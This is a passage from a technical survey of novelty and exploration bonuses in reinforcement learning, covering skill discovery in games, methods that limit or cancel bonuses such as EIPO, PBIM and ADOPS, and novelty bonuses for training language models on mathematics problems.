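This comparison combines two advantages, because an agent that reaches its subgoals more often also explores from them more often, and so may find better ones. To separate these effects, the researchers collected a fixed set of novel states in Montezuma's Revenge and let each method build its own classifiers from them. Averaged over four runs, the new method ended with about 1,100 points and Pixel Equality with 0.

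The gap is large, but Pixel Equality allows almost no difference anywhere in the image, so a changed score or a lost life can make a subgoal unreachable. The 2025 skill graph, which accepted images that were only roughly similar, was not among the baselines. The 1,100 points are also well below RND's 2018 average of 8,152, although the learning algorithms differed and the RND runs were very long.

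### The costs of finding features

The method works only if the candidate features include the one that matters. Bagaria and colleagues used a simple program that detects outlines against a fixed background for KeyCorridor and VisualTaxi, but they needed a large pretrained segmentation model for Montezuma's Revenge. They acknowledge that both tools favour distinct objects, so the tools might miss a gradual change such as an egg cooking in a pan.

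Attribution explains why a state received a high novelty score but doesn't show that the event was useful. Some subgoals in Montezuma's Revenge depended on enemies whose movement the agent couldn't control. One required picking up a key with exactly one life left. Another applied in many rooms but only required the player to be in a certain part of the screen, which makes it an option for low-level exploration.

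The results were not very sensitive to the thresholds for how large a spike had to be and how much a feature had to contribute. The researchers varied both from one to three standard deviations, with three runs per setting, and most settings reached more than 1,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge. Lower feature thresholds consistently worked better. The researchers say this is because lower thresholds produce classifiers that apply more broadly. This explanation is puzzling because a lower threshold keeps more features, which should make a classifier stricter.

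The number of options grew quickly at first and then levelled off at around 200. A computer can handle that many, but a large collection undoes some of the benefit of having options. An agent looking for the right sequence of four by chance would have 1.6 billion sequences to try with 200 options, compared with 10,000 with ten. To reduce this problem, the method favours options that have led to task reward or to places worth exploring, and skips a new subgoal if an existing classifier already covers a nearby moment. Three games are too few to show whether the number would stay manageable in a game as varied as NetHack.

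### Changing one variable at a time

If the environment already describes its state as a list of variables, no vision program is needed. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, used such lists to measure how much an agent gains from skills that each change one variable. They modified three existing methods, including DIAYN. Sixteen skills can satisfy DIAYN's classifier by going to sixteen different places without ever picking anything up. The focused version instead uses

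r = (reward for a distinctive value of the target variable) − (penalty for changing other variables)

One test environment had four rooms and four tools. The researchers assigned two skills to each tool and eight to the agent's position. Each tool skill learned to fetch its tool and return to where it had started, so the agent could run these skills one after another and collect all four tools. The table shows coverage, which is how much of the state space the agent could reach with chains of skills, summed over different chain lengths. The state space here includes both the agent's position and which tools it has.

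| Method | Original skills | Focused skills | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIC | 0.35 | 1.86 | 5.3 times |
| DIAYN | 0.62 | 1.69 | 2.7 times |
| LSD | 0.61 | 1.84 | 3.0 times |

These figures count skills rather than steps, and one skill could take up to 40 steps. The gain seems to come mainly from giving each skill its own variable, because another method that does this but does not directly penalise side effects covered about as much.

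The penalty mattered in another task, where the agent had to fetch treasure from a patch of mud without leaving five or more muddy squares behind. Only agents with focused skills succeeded, and they failed when Colaço Carr and colleagues removed the penalty. A very strong penalty also reduced performance slightly. All the experiments used small grids, and people supplied the variables and the number of skills for each.

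### Skills that people describe

MaestroMotif relies on people to choose the skills, but they can do so in ordinary language. For NetHack, Klissarov and colleagues described five skills. The Discoverer explores a level and collects items, the Descender and Ascender look for stairs, the Merchant trades with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to identify cursed items.

For each skill, a language model compares pairs of game situations, and its preferences become the skill's reward, as in Motif. Game messages alone did not give the model enough context to tell the skills' goals apart, so the researchers added the player's level and depth, and what had changed over the previous 100 steps. A larger language model writes code that determines when each skill can start, when it ends and which one to practise next. In the options framework, the reward trains each skill's policy π, and the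 code supplies its initiation set I and termination condition β.

For a new task, the language model writes another short program that combines the finished skills, and the agent needs no further training. The table shows success rates for reaching three places, including Delphi, where the Oracle lives. Motif trained a new agent for each task, as did the method in the last column, which used the task's reward and the game score.

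| Destination | MaestroMotif | Motif | Task reward and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

MaestroMotif also completed three long, multi-part tasks in 7–25% of attempts. One was to find the Gnomish Mines, eat there after getting hungry, and then reach Delphi. Neither Motif nor a language model that chose actions directly ever completed any of the three.

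The agent failed to learn most of the skills when it practised each one in separate episodes, so the skills had to be trained together. An agent can practise trading only after it has found a shop, and in joint training the exploring and stair-finding skills could take it there. Joint training is therefore a practical way to deal with the delay before a skill earns reward.

However, the researchers chose both the five skills and the tests, and the two were well matched. The tests included trading with shopkeepers and identifying items at altars, which are almost exactly what the Merchant and Worshipper skills do. Klissarov and colleagues note that the agent can't perform a task if no combination of its skills would achieve it. A person who forgot to describe a necessary skill would have to add it and train the agent again.

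### Skills from the order of achievements

A game's rewards can also reveal its skills. Crafter's rewards don't indicate which achievement the agent has completed. In *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward*, Zhou and Garg (2023) worked out the achievements and their order from recordings of an ordinary agent.

The SEA method relies on each achievement giving a reward only once per episode, so any two rewards in an episode must come from different achievements. It trains an encoder to give those rewarded moments different representations by maximising the determinant of a similarity matrix. If two of three achievements had identical representations, two rows of the matrix would be the same and the determinant would be 0. The average distance between pairs could still be two thirds of the maximum, which is why maximising that average worked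 less well.

SEA then groups similar moments and compares their order. If wood almost always comes before a table, SEA treats wood as a prerequisite for the table. It trains a sub-policy for each known achievement and practises those whose prerequisites the agent has already met. It also often explores from there for something new. The inferred prerequisite graph differed from the true one in 11 of 272 possible links.

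The table shows how often agents unlocked achievements. IMPALA is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Agent | 17 easier achievements | 4 hardest achievements | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 93.9% | 0% | 0% |
| IMPALA with RND | 93.2% | 0.15% | 0% |
| SEA | 92.5% | 49.3% | 4.2% |

SEA used 500 million steps, including those for the recordings, while the other two agents used a billion. The four hardest achievements, which include iron tools and collecting a diamond, are defined as the ones IMPALA had not learned, so its score of zero is expected. RND's score is more informative because its novelty bonus was meant to help it find such achievements.

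SEA learns its skills from the moments when rewards arrive, so it would not help an agent that has never received one. Zhou and Garg also changed Crafter to suit the method. The player couldn't lose health, and an episode ended after 100 steps without a new achievement. They made some creatures immune to weak attacks, so that defeating them would depend on earlier achievements.

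## Bonuses limited so that novelty does not override the task

A bonus can reward the right events and still hurt performance on the task. In the example house, a bonus for new messages gives the agent reward for opening the fridge and lighting the stove, but also for every other message the house can produce. If these bonuses add up to more than the reward for an omelet, the best policy for the combined reward is to keep collecting messages, even if the agent knows how to cook.

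Several groups of researchers have therefore tried to limit the bonus, whatever it measures. These methods have no shared name, but "conservative bonus" is a convenient term for them. Simple examples include NovelD's clipping and first-visit rule, and giving a language model a novelty bonus only for correct answers.

### How often bonuses help in Atari games

*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) compared four bonuses with ε-greedy exploration, keeping everything else the same, including the learning algorithm, Rainbow. Two of the bonuses were pseudo-counts with different density models, and the others were RND and the forward-prediction bonus of Pathak and colleagues. In ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes a random action a small fraction of the time and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best.

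In Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both pseudo-counts averaged close to 5,000 points over five runs of 200 million frames, far more than ε-greedy. In six other games known for difficult exploration, none of the bonuses had a visible advantage, and ε-greedy was clearly better in Gravitar. The six include Venture and Private Eye, where Burda and colleagues found large gains from RND with a different learning algorithm. Taïga and colleagues point out that these games got their reputation because an older algorithm failed at them, and that stronger algorithms no longer do.

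Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores in a few and lowered them by about as much in others. They were no more helpful in the games where exploration is hard. The researchers suspected that tuning the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge had made the agents explore too much, so they retuned RND and one pseudo-count on five other games, but the overall result stayed the same. Training for a billion frames on the hard games didn't help either. The comparison leaves out some techniques that Burda and colleagues had combined with RND. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, an earlier version of the study, that these techniques were critical to RND's final score.

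A comparison using PPO gave a similar result. Across 61 Atari games, *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) estimated a 0.49 probability that RND would outscore training on the task's reward alone.

### Paying only for what the agent can't yet do

One kind of limit is a gate, which switches the bonus off once it is no longer needed. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) tested a gate in Minecraft, the game that Crafter resembles. The agent had five minutes to obtain a requested item, one of 107 ranging from dirt to diamond armour. It received a reward of 1 for that item and none for any other.

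Kanitscheider and colleagues then added a bonus for collecting any item on the list, whatever the request was. The Nth copy of an item in an episode earned 0.5ᴺ, so the first earned 0.5 and the second 0.25. A copy counted only if the agent held more of that item than at any earlier time in the episode, so the agent could not earn more by dropping items and picking them up again.

The bonus helped, but it also distracted the agent. With a weight of 0.05, the first copy of an item adds 0.025 to the reward, so gathering 40 easy items earns as much as fulfilling the request. If the agent has never made the requested item, it is more likely to earn reward by gathering easy ones. The researchers therefore kept a running estimate of how often the agent succeeded when asked for each item, and gave the bonus only for items with a success rate below 10%. An item became eligible again if its rate fell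 back below that threshold.

| Training | Weight of bonus | Items learned |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | – | 17 |
| Fixed bonus | 0.05 | 43 |
| Gated bonus | 0.5 | about 70 |
| Gated bonus and a curriculum | 0.5 | 82 |

An item counts as learned if the agent obtained it in more than 5% of attempts. Without a bonus, the agent learned only things it could get on the surface. With the fixed bonus, it mined underground and made stone tools, and with the gated bonus, it made most of the iron items. The gated bonus also had ten times the weight of the fixed one, so the table doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. But the gate made the larger weight usable, since easy items no longer earned a bonus.

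The curriculum in the last row requested items more often when the agent's success rate for them was changing. Another version responded only to improvements and reached 79 items, but the agent kept forgetting and relearning how to get underground items. Practising one surface item improved the agent's success with others, which led to more requests for surface items and less time underground.

Each row comes from a single run, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. Kanitscheider and colleagues say variation between runs was low, but they describe the study as partial work and did not compare their bonus with other methods.

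### Letting the task set the weight

The Minecraft gate needs a list of items and a success rate for each. Chen and colleagues proposed a limit that needs only the two rewards. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), trains a mixed policy on the task reward plus the bonus, and a task-only policy on the task reward alone. The mixed policy may pursue the bonus as long as this costs it no task reward:

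maximise J₊(mixed) subject to J(mixed) = max J(task-only)

Here J is the expected task return, and J₊ is the expected return with the bonus included. Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so EIPO uses the current task-only policy as a stand-in and turns the constraint into a weight α. The mixed policy trains on

(1 + α)·r + b

and the algorithm regularly updates α with a step size β:

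α ← α − β·[J(mixed) − J(task-only)]

Suppose the mixed policy scores 4 points, the task-only policy scores 6, and β is 0.1. Then α rises by 0.2, and the task counts for more. If the mixed policy scores higher than the task-only one, exploration is helping, so α falls and the bonus counts for more. In practice, the policies take turns playing, and EIPO estimates the difference in score from the experience of whichever one is playing. Each policy also learns from the other's experience, which works only if they behave similarly.

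Chen and colleagues first built a small map to show the problem. A spot at the top gave the agent 1 point for every step it spent there, while dots in a corridor at the bottom changed position each episode and so kept looking new. The RND agent chased the dots and did worse than an agent with no bonus. EIPO did best over five runs. Its α fell for about half a million steps, levelled off as the agent found the reward, and rose after about a million steps.

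In the 61 Atari games, EIPO with RND had a 0.65 probability of outscoring task-only training and a 0.59 probability of outscoring training with a bonus reduced on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training, but in Carnival it fell near the end, just as the score jumped. A fixed schedule would have missed this change. On a smaller set of games, EIPO also outperformed RND with bonus weights chosen separately for each game.

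EIPO seems to help mostly by keeping the bonus from hurting task performance. In the games where RND beat task-only training, EIPO's average score was 436 on a scale relative to PPO, compared with 427 for a version of RND that also normalised the task reward. Both figures have very wide confidence intervals. EIPO's gains were less consistent with the forward-prediction bonus than with RND, possibly because the starting value of α and its step size suited RND.

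### One policy to explore and another to do the task

*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022) trains separate policies for exploration and for the task. The exploration policy trains on the task reward plus the bonus, as usual. The task policy learns from the same recorded experience using only the task reward, and researchers evaluate this policy. The bonus can therefore affect the task policy's training data but not its objective.

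Hallway is an environment designed so that exploring conflicts with doing well. The agent has to walk to a goal and stay there, earning 1 point on arrival and another for every ten steps it remains. In some versions the hallway continues past the goal, so a novelty bonus rewards the agent for leaving the goal. The other environment, DeepSea, is a grid where the only large reward is in the far corner, so exploring helps the agent do the task.

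With ordinary training, a slight change in the bonus weight could determine whether the agent learned at all. The separate policies worked with a wider range of weights, particularly in DeepSea, and in some tasks they reached high returns in up to 40% fewer episodes. But average returns were mixed. With a count-based bonus and the same learning algorithm, separating the policies raised the average from −0.06 to 0.22 in the longest hallway that continued past the goal, but lowered it from 0.74 to 0.42 in a DeepSea grid with 20 rows.

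Schäfer and colleagues blame distribution shift, the mismatch between the experience a policy learns from and what it would do itself. To correct for it, the algorithm weights each recorded action by

ρ = (probability under the task policy) / (probability under the exploration policy)

If the task policy would take an action half the time and the explorer takes it 1% of the time, the weight is 50, and a single step can dominate the update. Penalising differences between the two policies made the results more stable and even allowed the explorer to train on the bonus alone.

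However, staying close to a policy that hasn't learned anything can also suppress exploration. Chen and colleagues adapted the method with such a penalty and tested it on the Atari games where RND helped. It scored 1.54, compared with 436 for EIPO on the same scale. They argue that keeping the two policies similar is not enough, and that EIPO's constraint is the important part.

### Bonuses that cancel out

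Another approach changes the bonus so that it cannot affect which policy is best. It builds on a result that Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay the agent

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on later rewards. An episode of three steps, through states 0 to 3, shows what happens to the total:

| Step | Extra reward | After discounting |
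|---|---|---|
| 1 | γΦ₁ − Φ₀ | γΦ₁ − Φ₀ |
| 2 | γΦ₂ − Φ₁ | γ²Φ₂ − γΦ₁ |
| 3 | γΦ₃ − Φ₂ | γ³Φ₃ − γ²Φ₂ |

In the last column, γΦ₁ and γ²Φ₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel (a telescoping sum) and the total is γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀. If the final state always has potential 0, only −Φ₀ remains. The agent cannot change where it started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

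For example, let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 0 at the start, 2 beside the stove, 5 with the stove on and 0 at the end. The extra rewards are 1.8, 2.5 and −5. After discounting they are 1.8, 2.25 and −4.05, which add up to 0. The agent still gets extra reward for reaching the stove and turning it on, but the penalty at the end cancels it.

A novelty bonus doesn't have this form, because it depends on everything the agent has done before. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a simple conversion, which they call PBIM. The agent receives its bonus normally until the last step, when the algorithm takes all of it back with the discounting reversed. In a three-step episode with bonuses b₁ and b₂, the last step costs

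b₁/γ² + b₂/γ

Discounting multiplies this by γ², giving b₁ + γb₂, which is exactly what the agent had received. The conversion works for any bonus that doesn't depend on the agent's later actions, including RND.

A bonus that always adds up to zero can still help, because the agent learns about the immediate bonus sooner than about the distant penalty that cancels it. Forbes and colleagues make this delay part of the design. The bonus therefore helps while the agent is still learning, before the guarantee about the fully trained agent applies.

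With a large penalty at the end, the agent can also learn to avoid the places where episodes end, such as the goal. A second version of PBIM first subtracts the average bonus, so that the last step is no worse than any other on average. The researchers tested both versions in MiniGrid's DoorKey task, using a bonus based on visits to each position, counted separately with and without the key. The table shows how many million steps the agents needed to reach the goal reliably.

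| Bonus | Weight 0.005 | Weight 0.02 | Weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | failed | failed |
| Ordinary count | 1.46 | 2.88 | 6.07 |
| PBIM | 2.29 | failed | failed |
| PBIM, average subtracted | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.26 |

The results for the agent without a bonus differ between columns because the last two columns also used a higher discount factor, which made the task harder to learn. With the largest weight, the ordinary bonus changed the best policy most often, and the second version of PBIM learned almost five times as fast. It also reached the goal in fewer steps, averaging 51 compared with 62. With the smallest weight, the ordinary bonus was faster, perhaps because the agent learned to ignore PBIM's bonus before it had solved the task.

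### What happens in long episodes

DoorKey episodes last at most 640 steps. In longer episodes, reversing the discount produces enormous penalties. With γ at 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first of 1,000 steps leads to a penalty of about 23,000 on the last. Generalized reward matching (GRM) can avoid this by subtracting each bonus after a fixed delay of D steps, though a delay of 0 cancels the bonus entirely. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) proves that GRM keeps the best policy unchanged and that PBIM is the special case in which all bonuses are subtracted at the end.

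Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried these methods on Montezuma's Revenge with RND. PBIM never scored a point, although they ran each version only once. GRM worked best with a one-step delay, but even then it did significantly worse than plain RND. They also tested PIES, which reduces the bonus's weight to zero, in this case by the middle of training. PIES did well at first, but its score fell sharply as the bonus neared zero and never recovered.

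Their own method, ADOPS, leaves the bonus alone unless it would change which actions look good. Let V be the total of task reward and bonus that the agent expects from its current state, and let Q be the total it expects after a particular action. ADOPS steps in only in two cases:

- The action is worse than the agent's usual behaviour for the task, but the bonus makes Q at least as large as V. ADOPS lowers the bonus until Q is just below V.
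- The action is at least as good for the task, but the bonus makes Q smaller than V. ADOPS raises the bonus until they are equal.

Suppose the agent in the kitchen normally expects 5 points of task reward and 2 of bonus, for a total of 7. Switching on the hallway lamp would lower the expected task reward to 4 but raise the expected bonus to 4, for a total of 8. ADOPS subtracts slightly more than 1 from the bonus, which brings the total just below 7, so the agent does better by carrying on. If the expected bonus had risen only to 2.5, the total would have been 6.5 and ADOPS would have changed nothing. Unlike PBIM, ADOPS lets the agent keep harmless bonuses.

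The best results came from ADOPES, a version that phases in the correction as training proceeds and the agent's estimates of future reward become more reliable. Over 20 runs it beat plain RND with a p-value of 0.038. That is fairly weak evidence given the number of methods compared, although every version of ADOPS clearly beat PIES and GRM. A version with half the usual bonus weight learned faster still, so part of PIES's early success probably came from its bonus weight passing through a better value as it fell to zero.

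The proof for ADOPS assumes accurate estimates of future reward, which an agent in the early rooms of Montezuma's Revenge doesn't have. A guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged is also little help to an agent that is far from finding it. PBIM and GRM have this guarantee too, and they made learning worse. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of twelve families of methods, concludes that the relationship between an extra reward's rate of change and the learner's stability is still unresolved.

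### Rewarding valuable information

The methods above treat the bonus as something to contain. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, ask what a bonus ought to measure in the first place. They use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which a state includes both the agent's physical situation s and its whole history h of observations, actions and rewards. The value of such a state has two parts:

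V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀)

where h₀ is the history at the start, before the agent has learned anything. The second part is the value of opportunity, which is how good the situation would be for an agent with only its initial beliefs. The part in brackets is the value of information, or how much better the agent can now do because of what it has learned.

Watching static gives the agent plenty of new observations, but they have no value because they don't help it earn more reward. Searching an empty part of a maze has value even without a reward, because the agent can then concentrate on the rest. A cook in the example house benefits from learning that the eggs are in the fridge, but not from learning what the hallway lamp does. On this account, a novelty bonus works only when novelty correlates with the value of information.

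Lidayan and colleagues also extend the cancelling trick to histories. Their bonus is γΦ(h′) − Φ(h), where h′ is the history h after one more step. They prove that if Φ has an upper limit and never decreases during training, the best policy for the combined reward eventually comes as close as desired to the best policy for the task.

They illustrate this with 100 levers, one of which gives 10 points per pull. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried, and γ is 0.9. The extra reward is 0.9 higher for a new lever than for an old one, so the agent has a reason to try them all. Once it has, every pull adds 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 in extra reward, and only the real reward distinguishes the levers. Over 32 runs, this agent tried more levers than an agent without a bonus and still settled on the right lever. An agent rewarded for varying its recent choices kept switching between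 the right lever and others.

In Mountain Car, where the car has to back up one slope to gain speed for the other, rewarding distance from the bottom of the valley produced agents that avoided the goal to keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as a potential removed this incentive but didn't help learning, perhaps because the agent lost the bonus each time the car rolled back. When the potential was instead the greatest distance so far, smoothed over time, agents reached the goal sooner over ten runs and did not exploit the bonus.

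The greatest distance reached so far carries over from one episode to the next. Lidayan and colleagues criticise PBIM for taking back the whole bonus at the end of an episode, since what an agent has learned is still useful afterwards. But their own approach needs someone to choose Φ. Calculating the true value of information would require a full description of the environments the agent might face and the best way to learn in each, so in practice people have to pick a substitute, such as levers tried or distance reached.

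### Limits don't choose what to count

Suppose the agent in the house gets a bonus for new positions and has never made an omelet. The task-only policy earns nothing, so EIPO's constraint allows the mixed policy to walk around indefinitely. Under the decoupled method, the second policy receives a long record of walking that includes no cooked eggs. PBIM eventually takes the bonus back, but until then the bonus still encourages walking. These limits protect the task once the agent has some task reward to lose, but the bonus still rewards reaching new places rather than learning skills.

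The Minecraft bonus served both purposes because it counted items. Each tool requires materials and often earlier tools, so an agent can't make an iron shovel just by walking to a new square. Counting items raised the total from 17 to 43 without the gate, and adding the gate and a larger weight raised it to about 70. People supplied the list of items. Kanitscheider and colleagues did not try the same gate on a bonus for places, where it would most likely have sent the agent to squares that were harder to reach.

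## Novelty bonuses for language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, often on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward is usually zero until the model finishes and a program checks the answer, so a model that never reaches the right answer has no reward to learn from.

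Researchers have therefore tried novelty bonuses for language models too, and again had to choose what to count. Counting exact states doesn't work, because two solutions that differ in one early word never share a state again. A bonus for new states would reward any change of wording, much as MiniHack's step counter made every observation look new. The methods below count or compare unusual tokens, final answers, or the meanings of whole solutions.

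### Groups of attempts

Most of these methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each gets an advantage:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of six solutions is right, its advantage is 2.24 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.45. If all six are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

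This kind of training also makes a model's outputs less varied. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared models during training with the same models before training, using the same number of samples from each. The models in training solved questions faster at first but eventually solved fewer in total. As their answers to solved questions became less varied, they also gave fewer different answers to unsolved ones.

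Researchers measure this effect with two scores. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single solution, and pass@16 is the share of problems for which at least one of 16 solutions is correct. Suppose one model always solves the same 10% of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 10% chance of solving each problem on every attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 10%, but the first has a pass@16 of 10% and the second about 81%.

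### Counting tokens

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MERCI, a method that uses the coin-flip pseudo-counts of Lobel and colleagues. A second copy of the language model estimates 1/N for each token in its context, where N is the pseudo-count, and MERCI treats this estimate as the variance of the estimated reward at that point. Adding a given token to a given context always produces the same text, so only the reward is uncertain.

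A solution's total uncertainty is the square root of the sum of its tokens' variances. If 100 tokens each have a variance of 1, the total uncertainty is √100 = 10. Taking the square root for each token before adding would give 100, which would favour long solutions too strongly. MERCI reduces the effect of length further by averaging the variances over the solution's length.

The network gave high values to unusual lines of reasoning, but also to Python code and technical terms. MERCI therefore keeps only the highest-scoring tokens in each solution and drops isolated ones. It also removes code, meaningless repetition and rare characters that the model might learn to produce because they raise the bonus. As with MiniHack's distracting commands, people had to decide which kinds of novelty to exclude.

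MERCI also caps the bonus in proportion to the size of the advantage. With a cap of 50%, an advantage of 2 can rise to at most 3, and one of −0.4 can rise to at most −0.2, so the bonus never makes a wrong solution look better than average. But if every attempt at a problem fails, the advantages and the cap are all zero, so the bonus gives the model no direct help with the problems where it most needs to explore.

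Adding MERCI to GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.5% to 42.2%. Adding it to DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, raised the average from 42.2% to 44.9%. The results were less consistent when the model had many attempts at each problem. On the 2025 AIME, a 30-problem competition, adding MERCI to GRPO raised the number of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 15 to 18, but scores fell slightly on three of the other five benchmarks.

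On Spider, a benchmark for writing database queries, the MERCI bonus recovered only part of the variety the model lost under GRPO. The model's pass@16 was 94.6% before training, 82.9% after GRPO and 85.6% after GRPO with MERCI. Its accuracy with a single answer rose from 69.0% to 74.7% with GRPO alone and to 78.0% with MERCI added.

### Counting final answers

Song and colleagues ignored the text of the solution and counted only its final answer:

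b = 1/√N(x, a)

Here N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given answer a to question x. Even over many samples, models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, so an ordinary table can store the counts. The learning update applies only to the reasoning before the final answer, to stop the model from collecting the bonus by writing a different number after the same reasoning.

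This bonus helped models solve more of the training questions but didn't consistently improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it encourages models to repeat wrong answers. A wrong answer only needs to be checked once, but it still earns a bonus of 0.71 the second time it appears. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus the first three times it appears, nothing the fourth time and a penalty after that. Over three runs per setting, this version improved test results for both models tested.

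A count over all of training doesn't require variety within one set of attempts, so a model could earn a high bonus by giving the same rare answer eight times in a row. Song and colleagues therefore tested another version, which penalises each solution according to how many others in the same batch give the same answer. The two versions differ much as global and episodic bonuses do in games. On unsolved questions, models trained with the batch penalty gave 5.4 different answers in eight attempts, compared with 4.9 for the count with a constant subtracted and 4.8 for ordinary training. The batch version solved fewer questions during training but kept more variety at the end.

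Final answers work as features only when they are short and checkable. Different correct solutions are also counted as the same, such as a geometric proof and an algebraic one that both arrive at 12.

### Comparing meanings

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, compare whole solutions. A small separate network turns each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The bonus is

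b = 1[correct] · (1 − highest similarity to another solution in memory)

so a correct solution with a similarity of 0.9 to its nearest neighbour earns 0.1, and a wrong one earns nothing. ExTra adds the bonus after computing the GRPO advantages. Even when all six attempts are correct and their advantages are zero, the more unusual ones still get some encouragement.

When every attempt fails, this bonus is also zero. In that case, ExTra has the model continue a promising partial solution in a later round. It chooses the one the model wrote with the least uncertainty about each next token, a measure that predicted eventual success only moderately well.

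The table shows average results on six mathematics benchmarks for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Every version except plain GRPO includes these restarts.

| Version | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| Restarts, no bonus | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| Bonus for surprising text | 49.4% | 67.9% |
| Bonus for new four-word sequences | 51.0% | 68.2% |
| Bonus for new meanings, weight 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
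| Bonus for new meanings, weight 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| Bonus for new meanings, weight 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

Novelty bonuses based on embeddings beat those based on four-word sequences by 1 point on pass@1 and 5 points on pass@16. Hu and colleagues explain that a model can produce new word sequences by paraphrasing the same solution. Such paraphrasing is the language-model version of low-level exploration. It adds little to the chance that one of 16 attempts will succeed, so it makes sense that the gap is larger on pass@16.

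The weight of the bonus mattered more than the choice of novelty measure. With a weight of 5, the model did worse than with no bonus, even though only correct solutions received the bonus. With a weight of 0.5, pass@1 hardly improved. Embeddings, together with the restarts, added 328 seconds to each training step, compared with 164 for four-word sequences.

ExTra rewards variety only among successes. SD-E², from Mishra, Lukas and Lahlou (2026), in *SD-E²*, does the reverse. The model writes several strategies in one response, and if none gives the right answer, it earns

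min(β, ρ · number of distinct strategies · their average dissimilarity)

where ρ sets how fast the reward grows and β is its upper limit. With ρ at 0.1, four distinct strategies with an average dissimilarity of 0.5 earn 0.2. Once any strategy is right, a fixed reward of 1 replaces this amount, so more variety earns nothing extra.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, SD-E² raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54.66% before training to 82.03%. Most of that 27.4-point gain came from reinforcement learning in general, since the same model reached 76.80% with GRPO rewards for correctness, format and length. Adding an exploration reward that counted strategies without comparing their meanings brought it to 80.52%. SD-E² therefore beat these two baselines by 5.23 and 1.51 points. The smaller difference amounts to 20 of 1,319 problems, and the confidence intervals overlap.

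SD-E² produced 9.78 strategies per response, compared with 5.7 for the counting version, but its responses averaged only 291 tokens, or about 30 per strategy, so many of the strategies can hardly have been complete solutions. On harder AIME problems, accuracy rose from 9.87% with the counting version to 13.28%, although the number of strategies fell slightly. On medical questions, accuracy rose by 0.88 points.

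### Surprising but correct solutions

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) also gave a bonus only for correct solutions, but they measured novelty as surprise, meaning how unlikely each token was under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The solutions ran to about 25,000 tokens, most of them predictable, so an average over all tokens barely differed between solutions. The researchers therefore averaged only the 100 most surprising tokens. They then compared this average across correct solutions to the same problem and adjusted each solution's reward by between −0.2 and 0.2.

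The reference model never changes, so the standard of novelty stays the same throughout training. A solution therefore keeps the same surprise score however often the model generates it, whereas a count would rise each time. Only the comparison with other correct solutions limits the reward for repeating a solution.

The researchers trained the model only on logic puzzles and tested it on mathematics. On the 100 problems of OlymMATH-Hard, the share solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) was 29% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 36% with the bonus. The average success rate of a single attempt (pass@1) hardly changed, at 2.8% and 3.2%. Results on the training puzzles were mixed. In the version with the best mathematics results, accuracy on one puzzle type fell from 79.5% to 46.0% compared with ordinary training, while on another it rose from 53.5% to 66.7%.

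Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the mathematics gain to the model's willingness to change course. Ordinary training made the model propose tentative ideas 70% less often and abandon an approach 80% less often, and the bonus restored much of this behaviour. On the 16 problems that only the bonus-trained model solved, the behaviour appeared in 3 of 24 successful attempts (12.5%) and 8 of 488 failed ones (1.6%). The other 21 successes didn't show it, so it can explain only part of the gain. The experiment used only one base model.

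### Agents that predict in words

Language models can also act as agents. GLANCE, a method from Li and colleagues, rewards an agent when its verbal predictions don't match what it sees. In the tests described earlier, it improved results only slightly on average. The prediction error also trains the part of the agent that processes images, while the language part stays frozen, so the agent learns to notice visual details that its predictions depend on.

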